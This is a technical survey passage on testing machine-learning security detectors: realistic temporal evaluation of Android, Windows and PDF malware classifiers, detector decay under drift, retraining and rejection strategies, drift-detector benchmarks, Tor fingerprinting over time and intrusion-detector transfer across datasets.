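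High F1 scores are also easy to get on such a test. A program that flagged every app would have 90% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 0.95. Drebin's 0.80 in the last row of the table is therefore worse than flagging everything, even though it looks much better than 0.47. If only 10% of the apps were malware, the program that flagged every app would score 0.18.

Pendlebury and colleagues retested MaMaDroid, a classifier that models the order in which an app calls system functions. Its developers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. In the retest, its F1 score under cross-validation was 0.97 with 90% malware and 0.83 with 10%. With 10% malware and training apps that all predated the test apps, the score fell to 0.32.

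### When a biased test gives a lower score

Some researchers have collected malicious apps from one period and harmless apps from another. A classifier trained on these apps can learn to separate them partly by age. If the harmless apps are newer, for example, they may call system functions that did not exist when the malware was written, and the classifier may treat those calls as a sign of safety.

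Pendlebury and colleagues warned that mismatched periods produce artificially high scores. In their experiment, Drebin scored 0.77 with mismatched periods and 0.58 in the realistic test. On the larger dataset, however, mismatched periods gave a lower score (0.30) than the realistic test (0.47).

Kan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A plausible reason is that a shortcut based on app age helps when the age difference between malicious and harmless apps is the same in the test as in training, but causes errors when it changes. A biased test can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

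### Three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test. Here Tr is the training set, Ts is the test set, and time(s) is the date of app s. They divide the test period into slots of equal length Δ, such as a month.

1. Training comes before testing: time(sᵢ) < time(sⱼ) for every sᵢ in Tr and every sⱼ in Ts.
2. Malicious and harmless apps come from the same period: in the slot that starts at t, both kinds satisfy t ≤ time(s) < t + Δ.
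3. The test has a realistic share of malware: δ ≈ σ̂, where δ is the average share of malware in the test and σ̂ is the estimated share in use.

The second rule is stated slightly differently here because the original formula requires every date in a slot to lie between that slot's earliest and latest dates, which is always true. The text accompanying the formula makes the intended meaning clear.

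Allix et al. and Miller et al. had already proposed the first rule, but it is not enough alone. The MaMaDroid evaluation included tests in date order, yet its malicious and harmless apps came from different periods and its test sets had far too much malware. None of the three rules covers the dates of the labels, which made the biggest difference in Miller et al.'s experiment. This omission matters most in the first months of the test, because many of the 2014 apps would not yet have had their final labels in January 2015.

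### The area under the performance curve

A single F1 score for four years hides when the errors occurred. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score for each month and summarise the curve by the area under it. They call this the area under time, or AUT. For a measure f, such as the F1 score, and N test slots,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1,

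where f(xₖ) is the score in slot k. This is the trapezoid rule: it joins neighbouring scores with straight lines, adds up the area below them, and divides by the length of the period so that a perfect classifier gets 1.

If a classifier's F1 scores over four months are 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50. The AUT is the mean of these three averages, 0.633. The ordinary average of the four scores is 0.625, slightly different because AUT counts the first and last months half as much as the others.

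AUT does not show whether a classifier is getting better or worse, since the same four scores in reverse order also give 0.63. It also weights every month equally, however few apps the month contains. Chow and colleagues found only 75 samples for December 2016 in their matching dataset, so that month's score is less reliable than most.

Kan and colleagues also report AUT for shorter periods, which shows most of the decline in the first three years.

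| Test period | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The length of the test period can change which classifier seems better. Pendlebury and colleagues found that the neural network withstood change best over two test years, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 for Drebin, but this advantage disappeared over four years.

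Chow and colleagues call this problem "temporal luck". They trained classifiers on one year and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. Drebin's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 and DeepDrebin's from 0.55 to 0.82. A third classifier, MalScan, scored well below Drebin in the first three pairs but above it in the last, with 0.83. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such splits. Drebin (0.72 ± 0.06) and DeepDrebin (0.70 ± 0.10) had nearly equal means, but Drebin's scores varied less.

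### Choosing the share of malware in training

The third rule applies only to the test. Developers are free to train on any share of malware that helps, and Kan and colleagues describe a procedure for finding one:

1. Set aside the last four months of the training year for validation, with a realistic share of malware.
2. Remove some of the harmless apps from the remaining months, so that malware makes up, say, 5% of them, then 10%, and so on. Train a classifier on each version.
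3. Calculate each classifier's AUT on the validation months for the chosen measure, and discard any classifier whose error rate exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Keep the share of malware that gives the highest AUT, and retrain on the whole year with that share.

The procedure never uses the test data, so it doesn't break the first rule. These were the results for Drebin over the four test years.

| Aim | Malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | AUT, F1 | AUT, precision | AUT, recall |
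|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | about 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Highest F1 | 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Highest precision | 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Highest recall | 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Tuning the share of malware in the training data to maximize F1 raised Drebin's score by 0.01. The tuned classifier caught about 2,800 more malicious apps but raised almost 9,000 more false alarms, which many operators would consider a bad trade. DeepDrebin's score rose more, from 0.49 to 0.53, with 20% malware in training. MaMaDroid improved the most in the first version of the experiment, where its score over two years of testing rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

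The error limits set in validation did not hold on later apps. When tuning for recall, Kan and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of at most 5%, but Drebin's rate on the later apps was about 27%. Tuning for precision also failed over the full period, though it helped slightly in the first two years. Four months of validation data were evidently not enough to predict how the classifiers would behave years later.

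### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues tried the same approach on two other kinds of file, where performance was much steadier.

The Windows test used EMBER, a dataset of 255,499 harmless and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018. A classifier made of many decision trees, trained on the first three months and tested on the other 21, had an AUT of 0.80 for the F1 score, which tuning raised to 0.83. Recall fell sharply at the start of 2018, at least partly because EMBER's creators had deliberately included harder malware for that year.

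The PDF test used data collected for Hidost, a tool that reads a document's structure. The data covered 14 weeks in 2012 and included about 1.47 million harmless files and 102,000 malicious ones. A random forest trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten, and 0.98 after tuning.

The length of the test accounts for some of the difference, since ten weeks gives attackers little time to change their methods. But Drebin's AUT was already down to 0.75 in its first three months, so Android malware was harder to classify even over a short period.

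Kan and colleagues suggest that the rest depends on how fast each technology changes. Android and its apps change quickly, and apps come from many markets. Windows has a longer development cycle. The PDF format is stable, and many malicious PDFs rely on embedded JavaScript, which may make them easier to spot. These explanations are reasonable, but neither case study tested them.

The labelling thresholds also differed. A Windows program counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, compared with four for an Android app and five for a PDF. Malware that 40 engines recognise is probably easier for a classifier to detect too. Kan and colleagues had no reliable estimate of how common malware is among Windows programs or PDFs, so they kept the proportions in the datasets, about 37% for Windows programs and 7% for PDFs. The results show that a classifier can remain accurate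 for months without an update in some settings, but they don't allow a precise comparison with Android.

### How common is Android malware?

The 10% share of malware is a compromise between several estimates. Kan and colleagues cite about 6% from a security company, 8% from a study of app markets, 6% to 10% from Google's 2017 security report, and 16.3% for AndroZoo as a whole. They warn against treating 10% as a universal standard.

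The choice of malware percentage within this range makes little difference. If Drebin's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its F1 score would be about 0.44 with 6% malware and 0.50 with 16.3%.

The results would change more if the share of malware were far below 10%. Chow and colleagues drew a uniform sample of about 27,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023, and fewer than 0.8% were malicious. At that share, Drebin's calculated precision is about 14% and its F1 score about 0.20. Google Play's checks keep out some malware, so the sample's malware share does not apply to every market, and it describes a later period than the *TESSERACT* data. Still, it suggests that 10% may be far too high for someone who installs apps only from Google Play.

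### Antivirus labels and grayware

Kan and colleagues took their threshold of four antivirus detections from Miller and colleagues, who had chosen it for Windows programs and a fixed group of 32 engines. To check how much the threshold matters, Chow and colleagues rebuilt their matching Android dataset with other thresholds and tested HCC, a newer classifier that also learns from malware family labels. HCC's average yearly AUT was 0.46 on the original data, 0.45 with a threshold of two and 0.50 with a threshold of fifteen. Chow and colleagues considered these differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

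The threshold did matter on another Android dataset, APIGraph, where HCC's AUT was 0.84 with the original threshold of fifteen and 0.77 with a threshold of two. A high threshold can make a test easier by excluding malware that engines disagree about.

The *TESSERACT* data excludes apps with one to three detections, known as grayware. Kan and colleagues put grayware at about 9% of AndroZoo, but Chow and colleagues found that a threshold of four detections removes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags.

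Kan and colleagues left grayware out because including it might put a classifier at a disadvantage if its developers had used a different threshold. This makes sense for comparing classifiers fairly. But an app store also has to decide about grayware apps, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the realistic score of 0.47 may still be too high for that use.

### Unreliable dates and old data

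Both versions of *TESSERACT* date an app by the last change to its executable code. Attackers can easily alter this date, and Chow and colleagues note that Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. Kan and colleagues report that in a check of 25,000 apps, the date always matched VirusTotal's first record of the app. But Pendlebury and colleagues had already reported a check of the same size when the data ended in 2016, so the check that Kan and colleagues report may not cover the last two years of their data.

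Creation dates can mislead even when they are correct, because old malware keeps circulating years after it first appears, as industry partners confirmed to Chow and colleagues. A test based on creation dates counts such an app only in the year it was made, although a detector may have to classify it much later. Since the detector is more likely to recognize these older families, the test could exaggerate how fast performance declines in use.

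An uneven mix of app markets may have the opposite effect. In the matching dataset, about 95% of the harmless apps were on Google Play, compared with 49% of the malicious ones, and 38% of the malicious apps were on the Chinese market Anzhi. As in the AndroZoo experiment by Arp and colleagues, a classifier could score higher by recognising the market, and none of the three rules prevents this.

Two datasets that follow the rules can also give different results. Chow and colleagues compared their matching dataset with APIGraph, which follows the same rules. Over the same years, the Drebin classifier's mean AUT was 0.72 on their dataset and 0.88 on APIGraph. The datasets differ in their app markets, label thresholds and types of date.

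The apps are also old, with the newest from 2018. Chow and colleagues built a new dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, dated by publication and with 10% malware. Drebin's mean AUT was 0.43 and DeepDrebin's was 0.44. The datasets differ in other ways, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the older ones, but low performance in tests with realistic dates was not limited to malware from 2014 to 2018.

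## How detectors decay as software, websites and attacks change

A detector that nobody updates usually gets worse, because the programs or websites it has to recognise keep changing. The speed of this decline varies widely. Some Android classifiers miss about half of all malware within three years of training, whereas a Windows classifier can still score well three months after its newest training data.

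### Causes of decay

Detectors decay partly because new malware families appear that the classifier never trained on. Existing families can change too. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared the features of ten families that appeared in every year of their Android data up to 2024. Most, including Airpush and Plankton, changed little from year to year, but Umpay, Fakeapp and Dnotua changed sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018.

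New versions of an operating system change what ordinary software looks like. An app written for a new version of Android may call functions that did not exist when the classifier was trained. The classifier has no weights for those calls, so it has to rely on the older features that remain. Redesigning a website has a similar effect on fingerprinting because it changes what a page loads.

Malware authors also change their programs on purpose. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for example, obscures its manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, to hinder analysis. Unlike ordinary drift, such changes can be a response to a particular detector. The next version of Android will arrive whether or not an app store adopts a new classifier, but attackers have no reason to work around the classifier until someone uses it. An archive of old malware therefore contains attempts to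 evade the antivirus products of its day, but not detectors built later.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues built LAMDA to measure drift over a longer period than earlier Android datasets covered. The dataset contains 1,008,381 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2013 to 2025 excluding 2015, and about 37% are malicious. The antivirus labels follow the same four-detection rule as *TESSERACT*.

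The researchers trained several classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test with little drift. They then tested the classifiers, without updating them, on apps from later years. LightGBM, which appears in the table, combines many decision trees.

| Measure | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, LightGBM | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
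| F1 score, neural network | 0.972 | 0.566 | 0.476 |
| F1 score, linear support vector machine | 0.950 | 0.529 | 0.419 |
| Malware missed, LightGBM | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| False positive rate, LightGBM | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the decline was in recall. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. The decline was uneven. F1 scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024.

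The latest F1 scores are a poor measure of decay because the share of malware falls sharply at the end of the dataset. LAMDA has 794 malicious apps for 2024 and only 23 for 2025, alongside 44,640 harmless ones. At LightGBM's average false positive rate for the later years, a classifier would raise about 580 false alarms on those harmless apps, so its F1 score would be about 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious ones. The share of malware missed is better evidence because it does not depend on this ratio, although averaging it across years gives the few malicious apps from 2025 as much weight as the tens of thousands from 2020.

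Doubtful labels were probably not the main reason for the decline. Haque and colleagues repeated the test with only the malware that exactly four antivirus engines had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. Each time, LightGBM's F1 score fell from at least 0.69 in the low-drift test to below 0.25 in 2016–2017.

The malware also became harder to group. The tool that assigned family names could not match 3.5% of the malicious apps with any others in 2013, and 84% in 2021. Malware may have become more varied, or antivirus companies may have started using vaguer names.

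The researchers appear to have chosen the 4,561 features using apps from every year, so even the classifiers trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 benefited from some information about later apps. This may have made the decline look slightly smaller.

Decay can also level off. On APIGraph, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 had an F1 score of 0.86 in 2013 and 0.67 in 2014, but then averaged 0.68 from 2015 to 2018.

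### Slower decline on Windows

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of decay over a few months. Its dataset has 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUROC of 0.997. They concluded that their features resist drift over short periods. They did not report a random split for comparison, but it could not have scored much higher.

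The classifier seemed to do worse on new families. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.997 for the whole test set but 0.899 for 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from training. Joyce and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty, but the base rate also changed. They tested both groups against the same 303,000 harmless files, so malware made up half of the full test but only 0.9% of the test on new families. At a 1% false positive rate, the harmless files cause 3,030 false alarms, which is more than the 2,709 malicious files from new families. Precision would therefore have fallen even if the new families had been as easy to detect as the old ones. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would have been a fairer comparison.

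*AsmRAG* (2026), which proposes a detector that looks up similar pieces of program code, reports a slower decline in an older detector based on the EMBER features. The older detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 on Windows files from June to September 2023 to 0.905 on files from June to December 2024.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, found larger losses over a longer gap. They trained 30 Windows detectors on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier, and tested them on 125,921 programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022. They ranked the detectors on four criteria, each scored from 0 to 1:

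- Performance at deployment is the F1 score on a random tenth of the original data.
- Performance over time is the average F1 score over ten four-month periods, weighted, unlike AUT, by the number of programs in each.
- Robustness measures how much malware the detector still catches after an attacker modifies it.
- Speed is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average number of seconds the detector needs per program.

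| Detector | At deployment | Over time | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

EmberGBDT, which ranked first overall, applies decision trees to features that experts designed. The other four detectors are neural networks that work from a program's raw bytes. EmberGBDT and MalConv performed equally well at deployment, so an ordinary laboratory test would not have shown which one would stay effective longer.

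Age may not explain the whole drop from 0.99 to 0.78, because the later programs came from a different collection. The best detectors' scores also went up and down between periods instead of falling steadily, which suggests that something besides age affected them.

The dates are uncertain too. Ponte and colleagues used the compile timestamp, the date stored in a program when its developer builds it, because VirusTotal had records of only a third of the programs. They removed clearly impossible dates. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared compile timestamps with first submission dates for 2.9 million Windows files and found substantial disagreement, about as often for harmless programs as for malware. Some ordinary build tools replace the timestamp so that the same code always produces an identical file. None of the machine learning methods Raff and Kapoor tried gave a useful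 estimate of the true order. Some programs in EXE-Bench may therefore be in the wrong period, which would make any trend harder to see.

### Simulating an attacker who responds

Because archives contain no responses to a new detector, Ponte and colleagues had to create some. They took 5,000 programs, and software repeatedly changed the malware in ways that left it working:

1. It overwrote unused bytes in the program's header, or inserted new content, including pieces of harmless programs.
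2. It submitted ten variants to the detector and read the scores.
3. It used the variants that looked least suspicious as the basis for the next ten.
4. It stopped after at most 500 queries.

In the table's robustness column, MalConv scores 0.18 and ResNet18 scores 0.01, so these attacks defeated both detectors most of the time, even though both had near-perfect scores at deployment. BBDnn did much better, perhaps partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a program and so misses much of the inserted content.

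These scores cover only the attacks the researchers tried. A real attacker might find a better one, or might be unable to query the detector 500 times. In fingerprinting, the detector is itself the attack, so Tor's developers and website owners are the ones who can respond to it.

### Tor traffic after two and six months

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* tested how the performance of five fingerprinting attacks changes over time, using traffic collected at an entry relay. The researchers trained each attack once, chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score at the start, and kept that threshold for new traffic two and six months later. Precision in the table assumes ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one.

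| Attack | F1, month 0 | F1, month 2 | F1, month 6 | Recall, month 6 | Precision, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 | 67.3% | 85.7% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 | 58.0% | 83.6% |
| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 | 54.6% | 81.2% |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 | 48.2% | 63.2% |

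The attacks started with recall between 91% and 96% and precision between 95% and 99%, and they lost more recall than precision. Deep Fingerprinting's recall, for example, dropped from 95% to 58%, while its precision dropped from 98.5% to 83.6%.

Precision would have fallen far more if monitored visits had been rarer. Robust Fingerprinting's false positive rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points in six months. With 1,000 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, its precision would have fallen from at least 47% to about 8%.

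This is still much slower than in 2014, when Juarez and colleagues saw accuracy drop below 50% in less than ten days. Several differences could explain the gap:

- Their classifier, W, was weaker to begin with and trained on only 36 visits to each page.
- They used the 100 most popular pages, many of which change daily. The newer monitored set includes pages such as a technical reference, which may change less.
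- They measured closed-world accuracy, whereas the newer test measured recall and precision in an open world.
- The newer traffic always came from the same client, and the researchers had removed artefacts from the start and end of each trace.

Neither study ran both the old and new classifiers on the same ageing traffic, so it is unclear which difference between the studies matters most. The newer result is closer to the loss that Fan and colleagues found over 150 days on ordinary encrypted traffic.

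### Retraining

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector regularly. Haque and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on LAMDA, adding one year at a time:

1. Retrain from the beginning on all data so far.
2. Continue training on the newest year alone.
3. Continue training on the newest year plus a small store of older apps, with 200 samples per year.

After the 2022 update, the average F1 score across all years was 0.85 for full retraining, 0.76 for training on the newest year alone and 0.77 for training on the newest year with the store. Full retraining takes the most computation because the data grows every year. The other two methods can make a neural network less accurate on data it was trained on earlier. This loss was much worse when the task was to name the malware family. After the 2024 update, full retraining scored 0.82, while the other two scored 0.13 and 0.12. These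 averages include years on which the network had already trained, so they partly measure how well it retains earlier training, as well as how well it handles new apps.

Retraining also needs correct labels, and researchers often simulate it as if these were available immediately. Antivirus verdicts change, so Joyce and colleagues checked each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. A developer who did the same and retrained on 1 June would have no labelled files newer than early March. By the end of June, the newest training files would be almost four months old. If a study instead supplies all of May's final labels on 1 June, the detector's newest training files are never more than a month old.

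Using the first available verdicts avoids the delay but adds errors. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, it lowered detection by 19 percentage points. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. A developer who trusted those verdicts would have trained the classifier to treat the files as harmless. These files are also hard to detect for a classifier with good labels. LightGBM's AUROC was 0.954 on the challenge set, so a malicious file scored lower than a harmless one in 4.6% of random pairs, compared with 0.3% in the ordinary test.

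Antivirus verdicts on some apps keep changing for years. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the LAMDA dataset's 21,359 malicious apps from 2017 on VirusTotal, 1,108 of them no longer counted as malicious, and almost half had fewer detections than before.

Fingerprinting attackers barely have this problem, because they can label their own crawls at once.

Other methods try to do without new labels. *ADAPT* uses pseudo-labels, the classifier's own predictions on new files. A confident mistake can therefore become a training example and reinforce itself. *LFreeDA* (2025) updates a Windows classifier each month without new labels and tests it on the next month's malware. The harmless programs in its test came from clean installations of Windows and common applications, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method handles changes in ordinary software.

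### Asking experts about selected samples

Active learning reduces the labelling work by choosing which new samples experts should examine. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. The classifier labels the month's new apps and records how uncertain it is about each.
2. Software selects the most uncertain apps, up to the number that the experts have time for.
3. The experts analyse those apps and supply the labels.
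4. The developer adds them to the training data, retrains the classifier and starts again.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that shows why detectors need updates. The F1 score of an Android classifier trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

Active learning still requires experts to label apps every month, and each app takes time. Simulations usually skip this work by using labels already stored in the dataset, which are available immediately. The method can also miss a new family if its apps look ordinary to the classifier, because they will not rank as uncertain and experts may never see them.

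### Rejecting uncertain cases

A detector can also decline to decide. Transcend and its successor Transcendent, which Barbero and colleagues introduced in *Transcending Transcend*, withhold predictions that fit poorly with past data:

1. The developer sets aside some labelled examples for calibration.
2. For each one, the system calculates how unusual it is for its class.
3. When a new app arrives, the classifier predicts a class, and the system calculates how unusual the app is for that class.
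4. The system finds the share of calibration examples in the class that are at least as unusual. If 20 out of 1,000 are, the share is 2%.
5. If the share is below a chosen threshold, the system rejects the prediction and can pass the app to an analyst.

Rejecting predictions can prevent errors, but scores that leave out the rejected cases can hide how badly a classifier is failing. Suppose that 10,000 new apps include 1,000 malicious ones, and that the system rejects its predictions for 1,400 apps. A score that leaves those out covers only the other 8,600 and doesn't show how many malicious apps were among the rejected ones.

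| Result | All apps | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Malware missed | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| False alarms | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless apps passed | 8,910 | 8,170 | 740 |
| F1 score | 0.54 | 0.82 | – |

The F1 score rises from 0.54 to 0.82, yet the system catches only 300 of the 1,000 malicious apps by itself, compared with 400 before. It rejects 14% of all apps but 60% of the malicious ones, so it is safer only if somebody deals with the rejected apps. If analysts have time to check 200 of the 1,400 rejected apps, chosen at random, they will find about 86 malicious ones. Drift tends to add to their workload, because more new apps look unusual when the data are changing fastest.

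A method that works on one archive may fail on another. CADE learns how far apps normally lie from the centre of their class and flags those that are too distant. In tests by Haque and colleagues, it had an F1 score of 0.89 on APIGraph but only 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless apps.

### Problems in testing drift detectors

Another approach is to monitor a classifier and raise an alarm when its data or errors change, so that developers retrain only when they need to. Tests of these drift detectors are themselves unreliable, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found. They looked at detectors that watch a classifier's error rate and compared three of them on the same artificial data, changing only the classifier. The table gives a standard score, the mean time ratio, for which higher is better:

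mean time ratio = (time between false alarms / time to detect a change) × (1 − share of changes missed)

| Classifier under observation | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranked best with the first classifier and worst with the second. The score is also undefined when there are fewer than two false alarms, so it cannot rate a detector that never raises one.

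Repeated alarms cause another difficulty. If a detector raises three alarms after one change, some studies ignore the last two and others count them as false. Iovine and colleagues instead set a time window after each change. The first alarm in the window counts as a detection, later ones in the same window count as repeats, and any alarm outside a window is false. Their own score is

M₁ = share of changes detected × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / window length),

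where the share of false alarms leaves out repeats. The choice of window still matters. If a detector finds 75% of changes, a quarter of its alarms are false and its average delay is 40% of the window, it scores 0.34. Doubling the window would raise the score to 0.45, even if the detector raised exactly the same alarms and each kept its classification.

Iovine and colleagues used artificial data and recordings of insects rather than malware, and they knew when each change happened. Their setup also revealed the correct label after every prediction. With malware, an alarm based on prediction errors cannot go off until the labels are available, and nobody can say exactly when a family changed.

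Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested drift signals on EMBER2024 by training decision trees on successive periods and comparing their rules. They tried several ways of dividing the time and measuring the differences, but only one combination, with fixed two-month periods, gave signals that rose as accuracy fell for every pair of malware families. They found it by comparing options on this dataset, so it needs a test on new data. Alharbi and Syed propose a fairer comparison for Windows malware, which would fix the methods in advance and measure how many weeks each takes to raise an alarm at the same false-alarm rate.

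### Change that nobody collected

Tests over time can measure only the changes captured in their data. LAMDA has no apps from 2015 because AndroZoo had no usable entries for that year. It has only 23 malicious apps from 2025 because few recent samples with enough antivirus detections were available. Haque and colleagues also left out apps that their software could not unpack, often because the developers had obscured the code. The test therefore lacked some of the apps most likely to defeat a detector.

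VirusTotal has a similar gap because it receives only the files that people or companies submit. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. They also cite earlier work in which an antivirus company could encounter a file 100 days before it reached VirusTotal. A test that dates malware by first submission may treat such a file as new when it has already been in use for months.

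## Moving a detector to other datasets, tools and machines

Tests over time usually draw the old and new data from the same source. A harder test is to train a detector on one source and score it on data that other people collected independently. Scores often fall sharply, sometimes to chance, and the detector that did best on the original data is often not the best on the new data.

### What a transfer test adds

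A held-out test set comes from the same machines, recording software and labelling rules as the training data, so a classifier can still use a shortcut such as recognising the attacker's computer. That shortcut won't work on traffic from a laboratory that never used that computer, so a good score on independently collected data is better evidence that the classifier has learned something about attacks.

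A bad score is harder to interpret, because the second dataset may define an attack differently, contain other kinds of attack, or be more difficult for any classifier. The two datasets may also have few features in common, which leaves the classifier with less information than it had in the original test.

When a detector fails on a second dataset, a useful check is to train the same type of classifier on part of that dataset, with the same features, and test it on the rest. If the new classifier does well, the features are good enough for the second dataset, and the failure comes from the move. If it does badly, the transferred detector may have been unable to do well there whatever data it was trained on. The check doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused a failure.

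### Intrusion detectors on a second network

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest drops in accuracy. A random forest reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT, which contains traffic from internet-connected devices. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy was 38.1% in one direction and 39.5% in the other, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

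The move to another dataset may not explain the whole drop. The transferred classifiers used only the seven features that the datasets share, while the original ones used every available feature. Hossain and colleagues don't report scores for seven-feature classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset. They also converted protocol and service names into numbers, and if they did this separately for each dataset, the same number could stand for different services. Logistic regression had 77.8% accuracy on TON_IoT, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged almost every record as an attack. Because about 78% of the records were attacks, this would give roughly the same accuracy even if the classifier couldn't tell attacks from normal traffic.

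Campos provides a better baseline. The test used CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which have the same features and largely the same attack tools but different network layouts. The table shows balanced accuracy for separating attacks from harmless traffic. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The first two rows show the best result from four tree depths.

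| Training data | Test data | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017, whole attack campaigns held out | 68.0% | 72.3% |
| 2018 | 2018, whole attack campaigns held out | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| 2018 | 2017 | 65.8% | 54.3% |

The random forest trained on 2017 data did as well on the 2018 data as one trained on 2018 data. Comparing its transferred F1 score of 0.776 with the 0.997 from a random split would overstate the loss caused by the move, because most of that gap has other causes, such as leakage. XGBoost did lose accuracy when moved, scoring 6 points lower on the 2018 data and 18 points lower on the 2017 data than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

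The F1 scores are also hard to compare because attacks made up 58% of the 2018 records and 20% of the 2017 records. A program that flagged every record would have an F1 score of 0.73 on the 2018 data, close to the random forest's 0.776. Naming the type of attack was much harder, and no transferred classifier exceeded 29% balanced accuracy.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that read each record as text. The datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018, came from different institutions but were used in versions with identical features. The paper drew equal numbers of attacks and harmless records from each. Within each dataset, the two models had nearly equal F1 scores, for example 0.997 and 0.994 on UNSW-NB15.

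After training on UNSW-NB15, XGBoost and RoBERTa both caught 87% of the attacks in CIC-IDS2018, but XGBoost also flagged 27% of the harmless traffic and RoBERTa flagged 78%. RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging everything. When trained on CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both classifiers caught less than 4% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the attacks in CIC-IDS2018 mostly involve large volumes of traffic, so classifiers trained on them miss the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. They did not test this explanation.

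XGBoost's performance depended heavily on which features it used. Atif and Ali first removed the time-to-live fields, which partly reveal the sender's operating system and distance. They then removed packet sizes, and finally three more features.

| Features removed | F1 within UNSW-NB15 | F1 on CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Time-to-live and packet sizes | 0.997 | 0.028 |
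| Both of these and three more | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The same-dataset scores did not indicate which version would transfer. The 0.812 score is optimistic because Atif and Ali chose the feature set by its score on CIC-IDS2018. An operator would need labelled attacks from the new network to choose features this way.

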